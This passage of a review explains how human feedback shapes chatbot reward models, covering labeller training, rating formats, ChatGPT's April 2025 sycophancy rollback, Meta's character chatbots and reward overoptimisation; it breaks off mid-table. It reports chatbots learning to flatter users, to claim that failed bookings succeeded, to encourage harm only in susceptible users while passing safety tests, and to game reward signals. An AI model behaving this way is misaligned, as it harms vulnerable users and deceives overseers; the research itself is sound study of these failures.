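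Training in regret did not carry over to a different game, about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training was too tiring. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for people trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time.

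The new question significantly changed choices only for partial return, by about 10 percentage points. Even this result is uncertain, because the significance tests assume that all answers are independent, although each group's answers came from only nine people. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the shift would be about 8 points.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as its points. The question had no significant effect on the measure they targeted, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret.

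Before analysing the answers, the researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first test of new questions, because they scored poorly on a quiz about the game or preferred a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome. Only 1 of 11 people trained in regret failed these checks, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group, so the training may have taught people about the game as well as about regret.

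Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that, for each measure, the choices that fitted best came from the group trained on it. If the training had only improved people's understanding of the game, one group's choices would have fitted both measures best. This is good evidence that people learned the measure they were taught, but the uneven exclusions still make the groups harder to compare.

### When better-fitting labels produce a worse reward

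The researchers then trained rewards on the labels and calculated the best behaviour under each one. They counted a reward as successful if this behaviour achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves.

Showing people numbers generally produced successful rewards more often, and so did training them in regret. Training them in partial return made their choices fit that measure much better, but the resulting rewards did worse than the control group's.

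This is probably because partial return leaves part of the reward undetermined. If both clips last three moves, adding 2 points to every move adds 6 points to each clip, so the comparison stays the same. But the change turns a penalty of 1 point per move into a gain of 1 point, so the van can score more by driving on and never arriving. Comparisons in which one clip ends early can rule out such a reward. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early, partial return produced successful rewards more often.

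Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that all the training led to better rewards, which their own results contradict. The opposite mismatch occurred in the spaceship game, where training in regret did not make choices fit regret any better but did improve the learned rewards. So a developer can't judge a new labelling screen only by how well the labels fit the formula. The evidence about rewards is also limited. The researchers tested many subsets of each group's labels, but in the practical experiments those labels came from only nine or ten people.

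### Whose judgment the labels express

A labeller who has learned to choose the clip with the higher score may be applying the designer's rule instead of expressing a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they try to change only how people turn what they want into a choice, not what they want. Someone who wants the van to arrive can still say correctly which clip earned more points, and an algorithm designed for such answers can infer what the person wants.

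The experiments cannot fully test this defence, because the researchers gave everyone the same aims. Participants learned a list of points, and the researchers judged the learned rewards against that list. The study did not measure whether training would distort aims that people brought with them.

After the main training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. In the spaceship game, agreement with partial return averaged 4.8, yet people followed it in 86.3% of their choices. Training can evidently make people apply a rule that they only partly accept. People tended to judge by regret even without training, so using an algorithm based on regret would require overriding fewer of their judgments.

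The defence also holds only if people have a preference before they see the question. If labellers construct preferences on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue they often do, a new question may create a different preference instead of revealing an existing one more clearly.

However, ordinary labelling screens influence people too. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that labelling guidelines typically exclude ties, which has probably pushed people's choices towards the Bradley-Terry model. Training is easier to defend when it tells labellers which part of the behaviour to judge than when it tells them what to value. With chatbots, the two are hard to separate. For example, telling labellers to ignore a confident tone could help them notice errors, but it also overrides the preferences of anyone who values confidence. Lambert lists as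 an open question whether professional labellers follow such instructions or their own values.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

The choice between ratings and comparisons also changes what can be inferred about chatbots from the labels. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers, and separate comparisons in which people could call two answers equal. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4.

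For 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats gave the same result in only 40.6% of cases. Chance alone would produce about 33% agreement, given how often each result occurred. But only 14.2% of pairs had opposite winners. In the other 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

Some of this conflict may come from ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the verdict of three others, counting half a point if only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the two formats the same way gives about 63%, so the formats may conflict no more than people do when they all use the same format. But the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo also gave matching results on only 42% of pairs, and differences between people cannot explain that.

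In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Comparing answers draws attention to how they differ, whereas rating them may draw more attention to whether each one follows the instructions.

The format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the small model's win rate.

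| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on that format. The evidence is stronger for comparisons, because the 0.7-point lead under ratings could be chance. A developer who evaluated only with comparisons would think that one method gained twice as much as the other, but one who used only ratings would see almost no difference. The students' judgments of translations had slightly favoured ratings for training, so neither format is clearly better for every task.

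Developers can also combine ratings with preferences between two responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used both to train a reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. This was the highest score at the time.

### Whether to allow ties

When a screen has no tie option, labellers' guesses distort the strength of preference that a reward model learns, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows through theory and simulation. The paper uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which

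P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ × exp(r_B))

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + θ × exp(r_A))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The number θ is at least 1, and a larger value means more ties.

Suppose θ is 3 and A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's. People then choose A 50% of the time, B 10% and a tie 40%. If the screen has no tie option and people split the ties evenly, A wins 70% of comparisons. Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would then give a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which is almost a quarter smaller than the true gap.

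The data still contain uncertainty when the labelling screen has no tie option. HelpSteer2-Preference required people to choose one of the two answers unless neither was valid, then averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair. Even so, 22% of pairs had an overall preference of zero because people disagreed.

### Tools for reading long answers

Other changes to the screen are meant to help labellers read. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) compares two screens used by six trained annotators at Google. On the old screen, they picked the best of five summaries. On the new one, they could highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and summaries, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. The annotators judged 500 documents on each screen.

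Average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. If annotators chose all five summaries equally often, raw agreement fell from about 67% to 57%. The new screen may not have caused the fall, because the task had also changed and the annotators had six months' experience with the old version. In the last 100 annotations on the new screen, kappa rose to 0.52.

All six annotators called the highlighting useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool. Records of the annotators' behaviour were more informative, because the frequency with which they changed their top choice was significantly related to their level of agreement. A developer could use these changes to find uncertain labels without asking an extra question.

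In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in which 160 people used both a standard screen and one that split each answer into separate claims, faded the less relevant claims and linked similar ones. People's choices matched the labels in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with the new screen and 61.6% with the standard one, but they took 18 seconds longer on average with the new screen. The improvement in matching grew to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded choices made with full confidence.

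The test used only ten comparisons and measured accuracy by agreement with earlier labellers, who can also be wrong. People may have read more carefully, or they may have relied on the highlighting to decide what mattered. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model behind the highlighting could introduce its own bias, so they kept the claims in their original order and let people open the full text. They also consider the screen unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, which a list of claims partly hides.

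The risk increases when the screen suggests an answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered difficult questions with or without seeing a model's two most likely answers. Seeing them raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. The gain was 5.3 points, and not statistically significant, on the 76 questions the model had got wrong.

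Displayed reasoning can also influence people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that a language model's arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people thought it was. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews earlier research showing that written explanations can make non-experts more accurate at detecting disinformation but also lead them to trust the AI blindly when it is wrong. Explanations that contrast several possibilities reduce this overtrust but can make people reject good advice. If labellers see a model's reasoning while judging its answers, their labels may reward persuasive reasoning along with correct answers.

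Asking labellers to explain their choices is also an unreliable check. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared chatbot answers, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 200 trials. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of those trials. Some then gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had not entirely lost track of what they preferred, but others defended an answer they had rejected.

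## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the April 2025 update

ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own ideas and decisions, whereas paid labellers mostly judge answers to other people's questions. A user's thumbs up may therefore mean that an answer was good or only that it was pleasant. A model trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic.

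### The release and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

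Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

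*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, whereas OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

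### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI is certain about what it changed and how it tested the update, but much less certain about why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part. It believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the thumbs-up signal probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

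Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But neither they nor OpenAI describe an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. OpenAI could have trained the same model without that reward, or with the thumbs ratings shuffled among the answers, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with eBay's star ratings.

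The version that OpenAI restored is another reason to doubt that the thumbs were the only cause. It dated from late March, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was sycophantic too. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain the March version's behaviour. In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs for a couple of years but seemed to be using them this way for the first time. However, OpenAI described thumbs in its first statement as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it may already have used them in some other form.

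### How a small weight can change the winner

A developer who combines two rewards usually trains the model on a weighted sum:

total reward = (1 - w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

Here w is the weight on the thumbs reward. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer explains the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The candid answer gets a primary reward of 0.7 and a thumbs reward of 0.5, while the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights or rewards.

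| Weight of the thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The candid answer leads by 0.1 on the primary reward and trails by 0.4 on the thumbs signal, so the flattering answer wins once the thumbs signal's weight, w, is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. At 30%, the flattering answer wins even though the primary reward has more than twice the weight, because the gap between the two answers is four times as large on the thumbs signal. A signal's influence therefore depends on how much it varies between answers as well as on its weight.

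Training enlarges these small differences. Suppose the two answers are equally likely at first, and the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point has a strength of 0.05. After ideal training, the model gives the candid answer 73% of the time if thumbs ratings have a weight of 10%, but 27% of the time if their weight is 30%.

The same arithmetic shows how several changes can each pass a test alone but fail when combined. Suppose a developer tries three new signals, each with a weight of 8%, and each favours the flattering answer by 0.4. With any one of them, the candid answer still leads by 0.92 × 0.1 - 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.06. With all three, it trails by 0.02. OpenAI named only one new reward signal, so its update differed from this example, but the example fits its belief that the changes produced the flattery in combination.

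### Why the A/B test could not catch the fault

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If users rate flattering answers higher, a test scored by these ratings will count extra flattery as an improvement, and testing more users would not correct this bias. In the example, raising the weight of the thumbs reward from 10% to 30% increases its average from 0.61 to 0.79, while the average primary reward falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

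Side-by-side choices and return visits both come from the same users and can contain the same bias. The tests on fixed prompts used other standards, but no release test was designed to measure sycophancy, so the only remaining check for it was the expert testers' impressions.

The A/B test may have correctly shown that users liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the complaints after the release came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, including one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Vocal users aren't a random sample, so their complaints don't show that most people disliked the model. The test's weakness was its validity, because it measured whether users were pleased but not whether the answers were good for them, which OpenAI also wanted to know.

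### Evidence that people favour agreement

The classic study of sycophancy in preference data is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It used 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. GPT-4 described each pair of answers using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a model fitted to these features predicted which answer the labeller had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, but no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

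In another test, the researchers generated persuasive answers that agreed with 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored these above corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably when the misconceptions were hard. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so the experiment measured how often a persuasive falsehood fools an outsider, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

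Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some forms of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

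*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of models through their training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, whereas every version with further training did so to some extent. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from people's preferences, so the result does not show that preferences alone are responsible.

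In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people who had a personal stake in the chatbot's answers. In one of three experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The table shows how the average answers of participants with the endorsing chatbot differed from those of the other group.

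| Participants' answers | Difference with the endorsing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | -10% |

The first four rows suggest that training on either ratings or return visits would favour the endorsing chatbot. The last two show a possible harm that neither signal measures. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair, so they may not have realised that they were rewarding agreement.

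The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of flattery over good advice. According to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may have arisen because users disliked being condemned. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because people often interpreted neutral responses as approval. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers asked whether they would return to the chatbot but didn't track whether they did.

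Labelling an answer as AI-written would probably not solve the problem. In another experiment with 801 people, participants rated responses lower when they believed an AI had written them, but agreement influenced their view of the conflict about as much as when they believed a human had.

Flattery was not limited to the withdrawn update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which users of the online forum Reddit judged that the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

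### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the ChatGPT update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained almost entirely on users' approval. Other language models played the users and judged the chatbot's replies, because training this way on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with safety training, repeatedly held conversations and then learned from the best- and worst-rated ones.

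The study had four settings:

- **Therapy:** users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence.
- **Bookings:** users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- **Politics:** users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded replies that were bad for them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the dangers of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

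The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, by giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

A calculation shows why the other 98% of users did not prevent this. Suppose susceptible users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for good advice, and other users do the opposite.

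| What the chatbot does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 1.00 |

The last approach raises the average reward by only 0.02, so a developer monitoring it might not notice the change. But in a conversation with a susceptible user, encouragement gets one point more than good advice. If the chatbot can recognise these users, it can learn a separate behaviour for them without losing any reward from the others.

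### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to each round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This filter often helped, but no version of it worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. It talked users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

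Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, even when all users were susceptible. When only 2% were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. These tests use general prompts, which lack the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because the chatbot almost always used it to justify harmful advice as good for the user. A language model that read conversations like those used in training could recognise the more blatant behaviour, but it often missed subtler cases in the booking and advice settings.

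### From simulated users to real ones

The simulation is good evidence that if some users reward harmful answers and the model can identify them, training can produce a chatbot that treats those users differently. It doesn't measure how many real users give such ratings, because the researchers set that number themselves. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users who chose the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

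Unlike simulated users, who judge every conversation in a predictable way, real users may seldom click a thumb and may change their minds about what deserves one. This would slow the learning, but a product with hundreds of millions of users could still collect many ratings from a group that makes up 2% of them. Real systems also combine thumbs with other rewards, as OpenAI did, and those rewards could limit harmful behaviour if they have enough influence.

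The need for cues about the user may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the effect persisted when the descriptions did not say that users were gullible. A chatbot with memory can also carry information about a person from one conversation to the next. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about factual and programming questions. That experiment supports the general mechanism, but not the claim that a chatbot will single out vulnerable people.

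### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That change could help OpenAI detect advice that users come to regret, but not flattery that they continue to enjoy.

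For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a test with fixed prompts, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic responses less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

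These are large improvements, and this time the A/B test measured the fault directly. But if OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scoring detects. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* makes this objection. It accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement for now, but warns that it may be more dangerous in the long run because users won't notice it. The simulated chatbot similarly replaced one fault with another when it stopped lying and began discouraging bookings.

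An average can also hide harm to a small group. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 responses will include about 20 responses to them, too few to reveal much about how the model treats them. Tests that concentrate on difficult cases are more useful for detecting such harm. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) reports tests for disallowed content that use conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI cautions that the resulting error rates do not describe average use.

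OpenAI kept learning from users' reactions. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides which model should answer each question. OpenAI continually trains the router on how often users prefer its responses, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about clicks and time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, but that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that flattery could also make users return more often.

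Some users found GPT-5 too formal, and OpenAI soon adjusted the model's tone. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the announcement, which promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

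## Meta's character chatbots and models of user reactions

OpenAI never established how much its thumbs reward contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. Meta has published more detailed results from its attempts to learn from users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind a service where people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta opened the service to the public in July 2024, after seven versions, and had released eight more by spring 2025.

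The researchers wanted people to use the characters more. They tested each new version against the previous one for seven days and measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which a user chats, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is how much a user chats during the week, averaged over those who chat at all. Neither can be used directly as a reward, because each describes a week of use and training requires a score for every reply. Nie and colleagues therefore trained reward models as proxies for engagement.

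### Two kinds of reward model

The main reward model learns from comparisons in which trained labellers read a character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers fit two Bradley-Terry models to these choices. A pointwise model scores each reply separately, while a pairwise model takes both replies together and predicts which one labellers will choose. Reinforcement learning uses the pointwise scores.

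The other reward models predict what a user will do after a reply. Nie and colleagues tried five reactions:

- continuing the conversation within ten minutes
- giving a heart
- giving a thumbs up
- giving a thumbs down
- writing feedback about the reply

Each model outputs a probability, u, that the reaction will follow. Training minimises -log u if the user reacted and -log(1 - u) if not. This method needs no labellers, but it treats a user who ignored the heart button the same as one who disliked the reply.

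Most replies get no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in their million training examples to 10%. Across ten versions of the assistant, none trained to earn hearts, the resulting model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. Training a chatbot to raise the score is a harder test than forecasting, because the chatbot can then exploit whatever else correlates with hearts.

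### What a chatbot learns from thumbs and hearts

Nie and colleagues found four distortions in users' reactions. One comes from timing, because users seldom give a clarifying question a thumbs up and instead wait for the final answer. Suppose a clarifying question earns a thumbs up 0.1% of the time and the well-informed answer after it earns one 3% of the time, while an immediate answer full of guesses earns one 1.5% of the time. Asking first earns about twice as many thumbs up. But Meta trained its chatbot on one reply at a time, so the question would score 0.1% and the guess 1.5%, and the chatbot would learn to stop asking. The thumbs model did score wordy answers above questions. Sharing the credit for a thumbs up among the last few replies, as TAMER does with a trainer's feedback, might reduce this problem.

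Thumbs ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. A chatbot trained on them can learn to flatter users and say goodbye. Han and colleagues saw this happen with heart reactions in a live test of three versions of Meta AI. The versions differed only in the weight of the heart reward.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
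|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | - | 0.72% | - |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | -4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | -16% |

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row. The test measured hearts per message, so ending a conversation early did not lower the result.

Most of the 28% rise in hearts probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also observed, rather than from the extra farewells. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so raising their share by 2 percentage points should raise hearts by only about 2%.

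A third distortion is that the share of positive reactions depends on the type of conversation. Suppose half of all reactions come from romantic role-play, where 90% are positive, and half from requests for images, where 50% are. A reward model could ignore the quality of the replies and give every romantic reply the same high score and every image reply the same low one. It would still rank a random positive example above a random negative one 74% of the time, counting ties as half.

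Such a model cannot help choose between two replies to the same message, because both get the same score. It causes problems when developers compare scores across conversations. If they train only on replies above a certain score, romantic role-play will dominate the training data. A chatbot could also raise its score by steering other conversations towards romance.

Meta had a related problem with its main reward model, which gave lower scores in longer conversations. When the researchers selected the lowest-scoring prompts for extra training, role-play and romance were over-represented fourfold. They now select the prompts whose replies vary most in score. This works better because a bonus or penalty that applies to the whole conversation does not change how much the scores vary.

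Finally, moods carry over from earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed the last ten minutes may give a thumbs up to a mediocre reply, so the reward models learned to rely on earlier signs of satisfaction instead of the quality of the latest reply. Candidate replies to the same message share those earlier turns, so these signs again give little basis for choosing between them. A chatbot trained on whole conversations could learn worse habits, such as avoiding unwelcome advice, because keeping the user cheerful would raise the score of every later reply.

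Earlier turns can also influence the chatbot directly. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of the conversation so far, and they now clean up the conversations used in training. But the reward model may also have favoured a bubbly style that tends to include emojis, which cleaner conversations would not fix.

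### Version 12

In the live test of version 12 (November 2024), engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed (+0.05%). The version had seemed to be a large improvement because, on prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any version. On internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors, the win rate was only 43.7%.

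The 95% confidence interval for the change in depth runs from about -5.6% to -0.2%, so the decline is barely significant. The lack of a gain is more informative, because version 11 had raised depth by 18.2% with a lower win rate on user traffic.

Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted to the user traffic behind the reward model. This explanation is incomplete because the live test also involved real users, so the reward model must have predicted their preferences wrongly, at least for the kind of reply that version 12 had learned to write. Using predicted user reactions as a reward may have contributed to the failure. Nie and colleagues cite the failure as a reason not to use these predictions as a direct reward, which suggests that version 12 was trained that way, but they don't specify its reward.

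### How overoptimisation develops

A rising score without a matching rise in quality is typical of overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's outputs.

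The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of the language model's answers have moved from their starting values. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score is

R(d) = d(α - βd) when the system picks the best of n answers

R(d) = d(α - β log d) after reinforcement learning

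α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors undo that improvement. The table uses the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

With these values, picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the best of six.

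Quality can fall with a wider search only if the reward model becomes less accurate as the answers become less like its training examples. Ordinary random errors would not produce this curve, because quality would still rise, as in the earlier example of 100 answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which therefore rewards length even when more length no longer helps.

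New comparisons can correct such errors. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. In Meta's data, reward models seem to go out of date quickly. A model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of labellers' choices in that month's batch, but only 56 to 58% in the three later batches. Retraining raised accuracy on the last batch to 74.2%. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a study by Wolf and others in which the gains from retraining shrank with each round.

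More comparisons also make more optimisation safe, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the true gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. This rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 25%. If K grows well beyond log M, the extra optimisation brings no further gain and risks doing harm.

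### A limit of 65%

After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The table gives their results for all eight versions released after the launch.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
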